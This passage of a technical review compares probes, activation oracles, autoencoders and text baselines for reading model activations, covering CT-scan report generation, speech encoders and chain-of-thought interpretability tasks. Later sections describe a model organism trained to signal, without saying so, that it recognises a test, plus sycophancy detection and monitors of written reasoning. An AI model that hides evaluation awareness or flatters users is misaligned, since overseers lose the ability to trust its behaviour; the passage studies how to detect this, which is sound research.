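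For a developer, the ranking matters less than the quality of the encoder it selects. After fine-tuning, the variant that the probe ranked first achieved 95–100% of the best score, while the published scores imply that a variant picked at random would achieve 85–93% on average. The probe's benefit is therefore smaller than the first range alone suggests, but the probe takes almost no compute.

### Scores with the wrong scan

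A probe can only forecast how well a language model reads scans if the model does read them. Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing the activations of the trained models in two ways. One replacement was random noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations. The other was the activations of a different patient's scan. The score that survives is the floor. These are the averages over the nine variants with Llama-3.1-8B:

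| Metric | Real scan | Another patient's scan | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy (CE-F1) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GREEN | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

CE-F1 uses a classifier to list the abnormalities mentioned in the generated report, then combines the share of these that are correct with the share of real abnormalities that the report mentions. GREEN uses a language model to count matches and clinically significant errors. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure how much wording the generated report shares with the radiologist's report.

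Using the right patient's scan raises clinical accuracy from 0.28 to 0.42, a gain of 0.14, so two thirds of the accuracy remains when the scan belongs to someone else. A model can reach a similar score without any information about the individual patient. For example, if 30% of patients have an abnormality and a model reports it in a random 30% of cases, both shares and the score are 0.30.

The gain over noise is larger, at 0.22, but harder to interpret, because the language model has never received such activations before and may write badly for that reason alone. BLEU-4 falls by more than half with noise but by only 0.02 with another patient's scan. Given the other scan, the model still writes a fluent radiology report, and its wording overlaps with the reference almost as much as before. A researcher who ran only the noise control would wrongly conclude that BLEU-4 is a good measure of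 whether the model uses the scan.

Subtracting the floor, which is the score with another patient's scan, also changes the comparison between encoders. The best variants of the encoder COLIPRI scored 0.49 on clinical accuracy with the correct scan and 0.27 with another patient's, a gain of 0.22. The worst variant, of BTB3D, scored 0.31 with either scan, so its gain was zero even though its raw score was about 60% of COLIPRI's.

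Liang and colleagues treat GREEN as a clinical metric, and its rank agreement with the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.97. However, using the right scan raises GREEN by only about 0.02 on average, no more than it raises the word-overlap scores. It also hardly changes the encoders' GREEN ranking. Based on the published scores, the variants' ranking with the right scans has a correlation of about 0.92 with their ranking on other patients' scans. For clinical accuracy, the same correlation is slightly negative. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that the probe predicts how well a model reads a patient's scan, and the 0.90 for clinical accuracy is more convincing.

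The multiple-choice questions have a different floor problem. Random guessing would get 37% of the size questions right, but the models got 45% right even with noise. Four of the five kinds of size question have three equally common answers. The fifth asks whether the aorta is dilated, and it is in only 4.7% of scans. A model that has learned to answer "normal" gets about 95% of those right without looking, which brings the average for size to

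$$\frac{4 \times 0.333 + 0.953}{5} \approx 0.46.$$

Comparing the models with random guessing would have credited the scans with the effect of this habit.

### The language model's share of the result

The agreement of 0.90 to 0.97 applies to Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four language models, agreement between the probe and clinical accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. Agreement with GREEN varied much more. It was lowest, at 0.20, for Gemma-3-27B, a general chat model that opened its reports with conversational remarks and did not format them as a radiologist would. When the researchers prompted Gemma to write only the report, agreement with GREEN rose to 0.50, with the same encoders and probes. For Gemma, agreement with clinical accuracy was 0.90, so its reports evidently still contained the relevant findings.

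With nine points, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to 0.87. The rise from 0.20 is still informative, because a single instruction about style caused it. Someone who had run only this language model with this metric could have concluded that probes are useless for choosing encoders.

The language model can also change which encoder looks best. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination of ViSD and CT-CLIP tied with COLIPRI for clinical accuracy at 0.49, but on Gemma it scored 0.34 and COLIPRI scored 0.44–0.45. Liang and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely determines what such a system can do. Their clinical accuracy scores fit this conclusion better than their GREEN scores, where switching the language model mattered about as much as switching the encoder. COLIPRI's organ-based variant had a GREEN score of 0.38 on Llama-3.3-70B and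 0.27 on Gemma, a difference of 0.11, while the best and worst encoders on Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.10.

### Probes that are too simple or too large

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 readouts. For size, density, texture and disease, agreement was always at least 0.57. For location, agreement was near zero with any readout that ignored the order of the activations and 0.96 with one that used their positions.

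An example with two activations, one for each side of the chest, shows why. Suppose the encoder produces $(1,0)$ for the side that contains most of the heart and $(0,1)$ for the other. If the heart is on the left, the sequence is $(1,0), (0,1)$. If it is on the right, the sequence is $(0,1), (1,0)$. In both cases the mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the maximum of each coordinate is $(1,1)$, so no classifier that receives only these pooled values can determine which side the heart is on. The language model can determine the side because it receives the activations in order.

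A probe meant to predict how well an encoder will work with a language model should therefore have access to the same information as the language model, including order. It should also test each ability separately. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combination of ViSD and CT-CLIP got 82% of size questions right, the best of any variant, but only 57% of location questions, compared with 72% for COLIPRI's organ-based variant. Across the nine variants, the probe's scores for size and location were uncorrelated.

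Increasing the readout's capacity helped only up to a point, and the two largest readouts, one of them a four-layer transformer, extracted less information than the medium-sized ones. Liang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the probe was fitting the task instead of the representation. Another explanation is that all the readouts shared one training procedure, which may have suited the smaller ones better. A large readout can represent nearly everything a small one can, so when it scores lower on new scans, the cause is the fitting rather than the activations. Control tasks would help detect the opposite problem, a large probe whose score is too high.

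### Information that the language model leaves unused

In a smaller test on abdominal scans, the probe results sometimes differed sharply from the language model results. One variant of an encoder called SuPreM had a probe score of 0.73 for location. With this encoder, MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, answered 78% of the location questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 34% correctly, the same as when it was given another patient's scan. The activations therefore contained location information that Llama had not learned to use. Fine-tuning only Llama would have wrongly suggested that the encoder did not capture location.

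Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for the same kind of failure in six general models that answer questions about photographs. If the question was whether there is a spoon in the image, software located the relevant region and blurred it. Zhang then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big),$$

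where $f$ is the model, $q$ the question, $x$ the original image and $x_\sigma$ the blurred one. A value of 0 means that the blur made no difference. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 40–97% of cases were below 0.05.

To test whether the encoders captured the blur, Zhang took 83 images on which one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was insensitive in this sense. Zhang then trained a linear probe on each of the six models' image encoders to distinguish the blurred images from the originals, keeping both versions of each image in the same cross-validation fold. The probes were 72–79% accurate, but the models' most likely next token changed for only 2–11% of the images. On images where Qwen3-VL was sensitive, the probes were 86–91% accurate and the answers changed much more often.

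So the encoders' activations contain a difference that rarely affects the language model's answer. Zhang calculates a gap of 0.66–0.71 by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, but this overstates the gap. A probe that detected nothing would still be right half the time, so the formula would give a gap of 0.5 if the answers never changed. The probes' accuracy is only 22–29 percentage points above chance. The 2% rate of changed answers for Qwen3-VL is also partly a result of selection, because Zhang picked images on which that model's output barely changed. The rates for the other five models, 6–11%, are fairer evidence.

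A more basic difficulty is that the probe detects blur rather than the evidence the question asks about. A model that can tell from the rest of the table that there is a spoon is right to keep its answer despite the blur. On one benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of cases and in none of the most sensitive fifth, which suggests that insensitivity sometimes leads to errors. But most of the insensitive answers were correct, and on another benchmark the least sensitive cases had fewer errors than the most sensitive ones. In a test on Qwen3-VL, blurring the whole image left the output nearly unchanged in only 6% of cases, so the model was not ignoring images in general.

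A stronger test would probe for the answer itself. If a probe on the encoder can tell whether there is a spoon in the images the model gets wrong, the model has failed to use available information. Fitting the same kind of probe to the projector's output and to successive layers of the language model would show where the information stops being readable.

### How the probing head changes the ranking

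Speech researchers met a related problem earlier, when comparing encoders without a language model. For each task, they train a small network, called a probing head, on the encoder's frozen activations. SUPERB, a widely used benchmark, prescribes one head per task. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) evaluated nine speech encoders with two heads per task and compared the rankings.

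On LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, the two rankings of the encoders for speech transcription were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlations for transcription were lower on Welsh (0.62), conversational English (0.56) and Basque (0.15). For the remaining tasks, they were 0.75 for speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings are of the same person), 0.66 for recognising what a user wants and 0.34 for recognising emotion. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that encoders have become biased towards LibriSpeech, which developers often use for both pretraining and testing. The correlations were calculated from nine encoders, so their exact values are uncertain, but some of the changes are too large to dismiss. DistilHuBERT was the worst encoder for speaker verification with the standard head, with an error rate of 9.1%. With the other head, its error rate was 2.85%,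 lower than that of any encoder with the standard head, including encoders 13 times its size.

In a follow-up, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking: a Case for Larger Probing Heads* (2023), the same group argued that benchmarks should use larger heads. They also gave the heads plain spectrograms, which involve no trained encoder. This is another kind of floor, and it shows how much a head can do alone:

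| Task | Smaller head, spectrogram | Smaller head, encoders | Larger head, spectrogram | Larger head, encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification, error rate | 9.3% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Emotion, accuracy | 48.5% | 67.7% | 65.7% | 73.0% |
| User's intent, accuracy | 12.6% | 62.1% | 42.3% | 79.0% |

The larger heads gave better results everywhere in this table, but the encoders contributed less. For speaker verification, their contribution fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.6, and two of the nine encoders did worse than the spectrogram. These results support using larger heads to build the best working system, but such heads can mislead someone who wants to know what an encoder has computed, because much of the improvement came from the head.

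Each head received a learned weighted sum of all the encoder's layers. On the emotion task, the linear head relied on the late layers, while the larger head also used early ones. When the researchers forced the larger head to use the linear head's weights, its mean accuracy on four encoders was 68.6%, compared with 73.3% with its own weights. The larger head could use information in the early layers that the linear head could not.

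Later work on sound has found similar reversals. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, tested six audio encoders on recordings in which several sounds may overlap. ASiT ranked second with a linear probe on the encoder's single summary vector. With a probe that compared every part of the recording with a set of learned patterns and kept the best match for each, ASiT ranked last and SSLAM rose from the middle to second. A summary of the whole recording can lose a quiet bird call that is obvious in one part of it. Ghaffari, Rauch and colleagues (2026), in *BAT*, likewise report that simple probes alter the rankings, which is one reason audio researchers still rely on fine-tuning. They propose a probe that learns which of the frozen layers to use.

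*Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) found that, for animal sounds, probes that read all layers beat probes that read only the last one for every encoder tested. Attention pooling helped with transformers but not with EfficientNet, which has a different architecture. The last-layer attention probe for EfficientNet had 105 million parameters and the encoder only 5 million, so even a good score would have been weak evidence about the encoder.

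The picture is similar for image encoders. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear probes with a light form of attention pooling on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-B) | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CAPI | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L) | 85.2% | 85.6% |
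| DiT, an image generator | 32.7% | 57.0% |

MAE overtakes BYOL, and CAPI narrowly overtakes CLIP. The encoders that gain most learned by filling in hidden patches or removing noise, which doesn't require them to collect information about the whole picture in one vector. They have the information, but they score lower on the linear probe because of where it is.

The difference comes from the attention probe's ability to choose among the patches, not from its capacity. A version with about 200,000 parameters reached 70.3% on MAE, while the linear probe reached 67.7% with almost four times as many. Much larger attention probes, including a full transformer block, added little. Similarly, access to position was what helped with the CT scans.

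No single readout is fair to every encoder, so the safest course is to choose several in advance and report the results from all of them. Extra probes add relatively little computing time, because most of it goes to running the frozen encoder, whose output all the probes can share. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) takes this approach with two linear and two attention probes per image encoder. It tries 25 training settings for each type, so that no encoder or probe scores poorly merely because of one unsuitable setting.

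## Results on the same tasks and how to choose a method

Few studies have tested simple probes, generative decoders and text-only baselines on the same labels. The closest thing to a shared test is a set of nine tasks that Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released in March 2026 in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Reading that reasoning is often enough to tell what a model is doing, so the tasks use questions that a language model answers badly from the reasoning alone.

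### Nine tasks about written reasoning

In most of the tasks, a method has to predict something about Qwen3-32B, such as whether it will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, whether a hint in the prompt swayed its answer, or whether that answer is one it rarely gives. A model can continue the same text in different ways, so a single run is a poor basis for a label. For the stopping task's test cases, the researchers ran Qwen 50 times from each point. They labelled the point "yes" if Qwen stopped 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 runs, "no" if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45, and discarded the rest. They also balanced the test set for length, since reasoning that is about to end is usually longer.

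They compared three probes that read activations with two methods that read only the text. The probes were a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe on sparse autoencoder features, and the text methods were a word-frequency classifier and GPT-5.2 acting as a monitor. The monitor received a description of the task and sometimes a few examples, while the probes for the stopping task learned from 46,160 labelled examples. A probe may therefore beat the monitor because it reads activations or because of its training data.

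For the yes/no tasks, the score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering "yes" gives 0. Each method had two results, one on familiar data and one on data from a different source, and its threshold was fixed beforehand.

The probes did best on the stopping task. All three had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles, even after training on subjects other than mathematics. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 93–100% of those cases, although only half were stops. There were just 58 test cases, but the gap is too large to be luck. The word-frequency classifier, which used only the text, also beat the monitors by a wide margin, so at least some of the signal is in the text as well as the activations.

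On other tasks the order changed, and most methods did much worse on new data:

| Method | Effect of a hint, familiar data | Effect of a hint, new data | Answer uncertainty ($R^2$), familiar data | Answer uncertainty ($R^2$), new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | below 0 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −1.64 |

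In the uncertainty task, a method uses part of the reasoning to predict how evenly Qwen's probability is spread over the possible answers. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues suspect that differences in scale between data sets caused the negative scores. The average uncertainty was 0.03 on one of the new data sets and 0.45 on another, so a probe could rank the cases correctly and still get the values badly wrong.

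On the sycophancy task, the linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83, but both probes and monitors fell to about chance when the subject changed from moral dilemmas to sarcasm. A baseline that measured only Qwen's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83, so a method could do well here by detecting uncertainty instead of sycophancy. On the task about rare answers, almost no method beat chance on new data.

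On average across the seven yes/no tasks, the attention probe and the word-frequency classifier were significantly better than chance on new data, and the trained methods did slightly better than the monitors. A conference version with five tasks, *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* (2026), also reports that methods trained on each task performed well and that the monitors generalised poorly. A later version with all nine tasks, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts and a language model agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and the optimised monitors often did no better than chance, and no method was best on every task. An ensemble selected on familiar data and scored on new data beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

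### Word counts as a baseline

The word-frequency classifier, known as TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and less weight the more other texts contain it. A logistic regression then predicts the text's label from these weights. If this classifier scores about as well as a probe, the probe's score may come from vocabulary, because activations also contain information about the words.

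Without a word-frequency baseline, a sycophancy probe's high score can be mistaken for a finding about the model's internals. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word frequencies alone identified sycophantic responses from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01–0.03 below the activation probe. The gap was 0.03–0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, so that probe may detect slightly more information beyond vocabulary.

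The gap between probes and text classifiers also depends on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones. On XSTest, which supplied the training data, the probes for four model families had AUROCs of 0.878–0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' lead was 0.20 for one family and only 0.03 for another.

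*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a reporting rule that researchers subtract the strongest text baseline's score from the probe's peak score and treat only the difference as evidence about the model's internals. The rule is sensible if researchers choose the layer without using the test data, as in *Why2Speak* (2026).

The baseline also needs the same text that the encoder has processed. In *Why2Speak*, the baseline was a text classifier that used word frequencies in the prompt. The probes beat it only modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards, which the paper takes as a sign that the decision forms during reasoning. That may be right, but the written reasoning could also state the decision plainly, in which case a text classifier given that reasoning could find it too.

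Beating a word-count baseline is only a minimum requirement. The fine-tuned text-only copy remains the better baseline for testing whether the activations contain more than can be learned from the text.

### Oracles, probes and autoencoders side by side

Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles further on individual tasks from the testbed to try to improve them. The oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. They report no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to say how large an advantage they could have missed. A linear probe takes seconds to fit, so matching it is a weak reason to fine-tune a language model. Bauer and colleagues advise people who train oracles to aim for the probe's score, and recommend oracles for complex open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer.

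*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has the most detailed side-by-side comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each response. They built every detector on the original Qwen3.5-27B, so none could have learned what the symbol means.

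Besides probes and an oracle, they tried the Jacobian Lens, which replaces the layers after an activation with their average linear effect and shows which words the activation makes more likely. Its best readout compared words about evaluation with words about deployment. These are the AUROCs for predicting the symbol from the activation just before the reasoning starts:

| Benchmark | Best linear probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout | Same readout, oracle's adapter off |
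|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The lens has the highest median and the oracle the lowest, but these medians are a weak basis for a ranking because they belong to the best of ten probes, the best of 22 lens readouts and the best of 18 oracle readouts. The last column shows how much picking the best readout can matter. Switching off the oracle's adapter lowers the median of the oracle's best readout from 0.632 to 0.362. But the best of the 18 readouts with the adapter off reaches 0.580, so training the adapter added about 0.05, not 0.27.

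BBH also has a shortcut, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any score in the table. Excluding BBH gives medians of 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle, which moves the oracle above the probe. The probe had learned from the original model's written remarks about being tested. A probe trained on the symbol itself would probably do better, but an auditor looking for unspoken awareness wouldn't have that label.

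The secret-word experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* seem to favour probes much more. Linear probes on the encoders' activations identified the secret almost perfectly, even on unrelated requests, while some oracles in the study usually failed to name it. But these probes only had to choose from a short list, and like the probes on the oracles' own activations, they may have recognised the copy instead of the secret.

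Verbalizers should have their best chance when no labels are available. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested them in this setting, on unexpected behaviour in mostly ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator changed the parameter names to a and b, Gemma made the error in only one of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the transcript whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, either without help or with up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

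None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. This held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model spent a night optimising the prompts. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time. In a post about the paper, the researchers add that most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that a model may represent more sophisticated behaviour more clearly. This is possible, but the tools have so far succeeded mostly on models with implanted secrets.

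### Choosing a method

These results suggest an order in which to make the decisions.

1. Find out what the text can answer. Denamganaï points out that a monitor with access to activations can beat one that reads the transcript only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. Asking the model is also worth trying. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules, and another model had to predict their decisions from ten examples. When the small models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, using the explanations gave 81.8% accuracy, more than any interpretability tool. When they had learned to give false explanations, it gave 73.1%, slightly less than using the examples alone (75.0%).

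2. If the question is known in advance and labels exist or are easy to make, fit a simple probe. A few positive examples can be enough, as Tyagi and Heimersheim found with spam. If the question is known but there are no labels, an oracle can score a fixed list of answers. A verbalizer's open descriptions are most useful when nobody knows what to ask.

3. Multiply the cost by the number of uses. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per activation. An oracle with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion for every token it reads or writes, so an exchange of 50 tokens takes about 100 million times as many. That hardly matters for 20 puzzling transcripts, but it rules out oracles for checking every token of a busy service.

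4. Expect the data to change, and test on a source that played no part in training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% of those on OR-Bench. A ranking may survive a shift that ruins the threshold, so a small labelled sample from the new source is worth paying for.

5. Decide whether the claim is about the encoder or only about prediction. Someone who needs a good alarm can use whichever method works best on new data, including word counts. Someone who wants to say what the encoder represents has to show what the activations add to the text, and needs an intervention before saying that the encoder uses it. Developers who are choosing an encoder for a larger system need a probe with the same access as that system, as with the CT scans.

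### Testing a decoder's hypothesis

Researchers can also use a verbalizer to form a hypothesis and then a simple probe to test it. Suppose an airline's booking assistant sometimes fails to mention the cheapest fare, and an autoencoder's explanations of those responses repeatedly mention business travellers. The hypothesis is that the assistant leaves out the fare because it treats these customers as business travellers.

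The researcher fits a probe to new conversations in which the purpose of the trip is known and both groups have similar routes and wording. The labels have to come from the facts of each conversation, because a probe trained on labels from the autoencoder's explanations would learn to reproduce the autoencoder's mistakes. The probe then has to work on conversations that express the purpose differently. If the claim is that the activations add information beyond the text, the probe also has to beat the text baselines.

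The researcher then shifts the activations from the business average towards the leisure average and counts how often the cheapest fare appears, using random and shuffled-label directions as controls. If only the real direction brings the fare back, the assistant probably uses this information. It also makes sense to change "conference" to "holiday" in the prompt and sample new responses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation with such edits costs one to two dollars.

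A probe that detects poorly can still provide an effective direction for steering, so poor detection alone is not a reason to discard it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one of the ten probes was useless as a detector just before the reasoning, with a median AUROC of 0.485, yet its direction was the most effective for steering. On a set of harmful requests, adding that direction raised the rate of the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the activations the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%.

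### A worked reporting table

In an invented study, a shop uses a language model to answer customers. A researcher asks an activation oracle four yes/no questions about each of 1,000 conversations. The right answer to each question is "yes" for half the conversations. The researcher uses other conversations to choose the layer and the wording, and reports four AUROCs per question, each with a standard error of at most about 0.02.

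The text-only score comes from a copy of the encoder that was fine-tuned in the same way as the oracle but reads the conversation instead of activations. For the swapped score, the oracle receives activations from another conversation about the same product. Matching the product is important because, with a fixed question, activations from a random conversation are unrelated to the label and would always give about 0.50.

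| Question | Activations | Text only | Swapped | Linear probe | Claim that the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer angry? | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.93 | The activations contain the customer's mood in an easily readable form, but add nothing to the text. |
| Will the model offer a refund? | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 | The activations improve the forecast, and a linear probe is enough to use them. |
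| Does the warranty cover the fault? | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | The product predicts the answer. There is no evidence that the oracle reads anything else about the conversation. |
| Does this copy of the model favour one brand? | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | The activations differ between the copies, and the oracle detects part of the difference. |

With only the first column, the warranty result would look better than the brand result, although it says much less about the encoder.

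For the last question, half the conversations went through a copy of the model that the researcher had fine-tuned to favour a brand, and the original and the copy had to give identical replies. The text-only score is therefore 0.50 by design. The probe may again have reached 0.97 by detecting some other trace of the fine-tuning. The oracle never trained on that copy, so its 0.76 is better evidence in that respect, but it might answer "yes" for any fine-tuned model. The researcher could test both possibilities by adding copies fine-tuned on something unrelated and checking whether the probe and the oracle output "no" for them.
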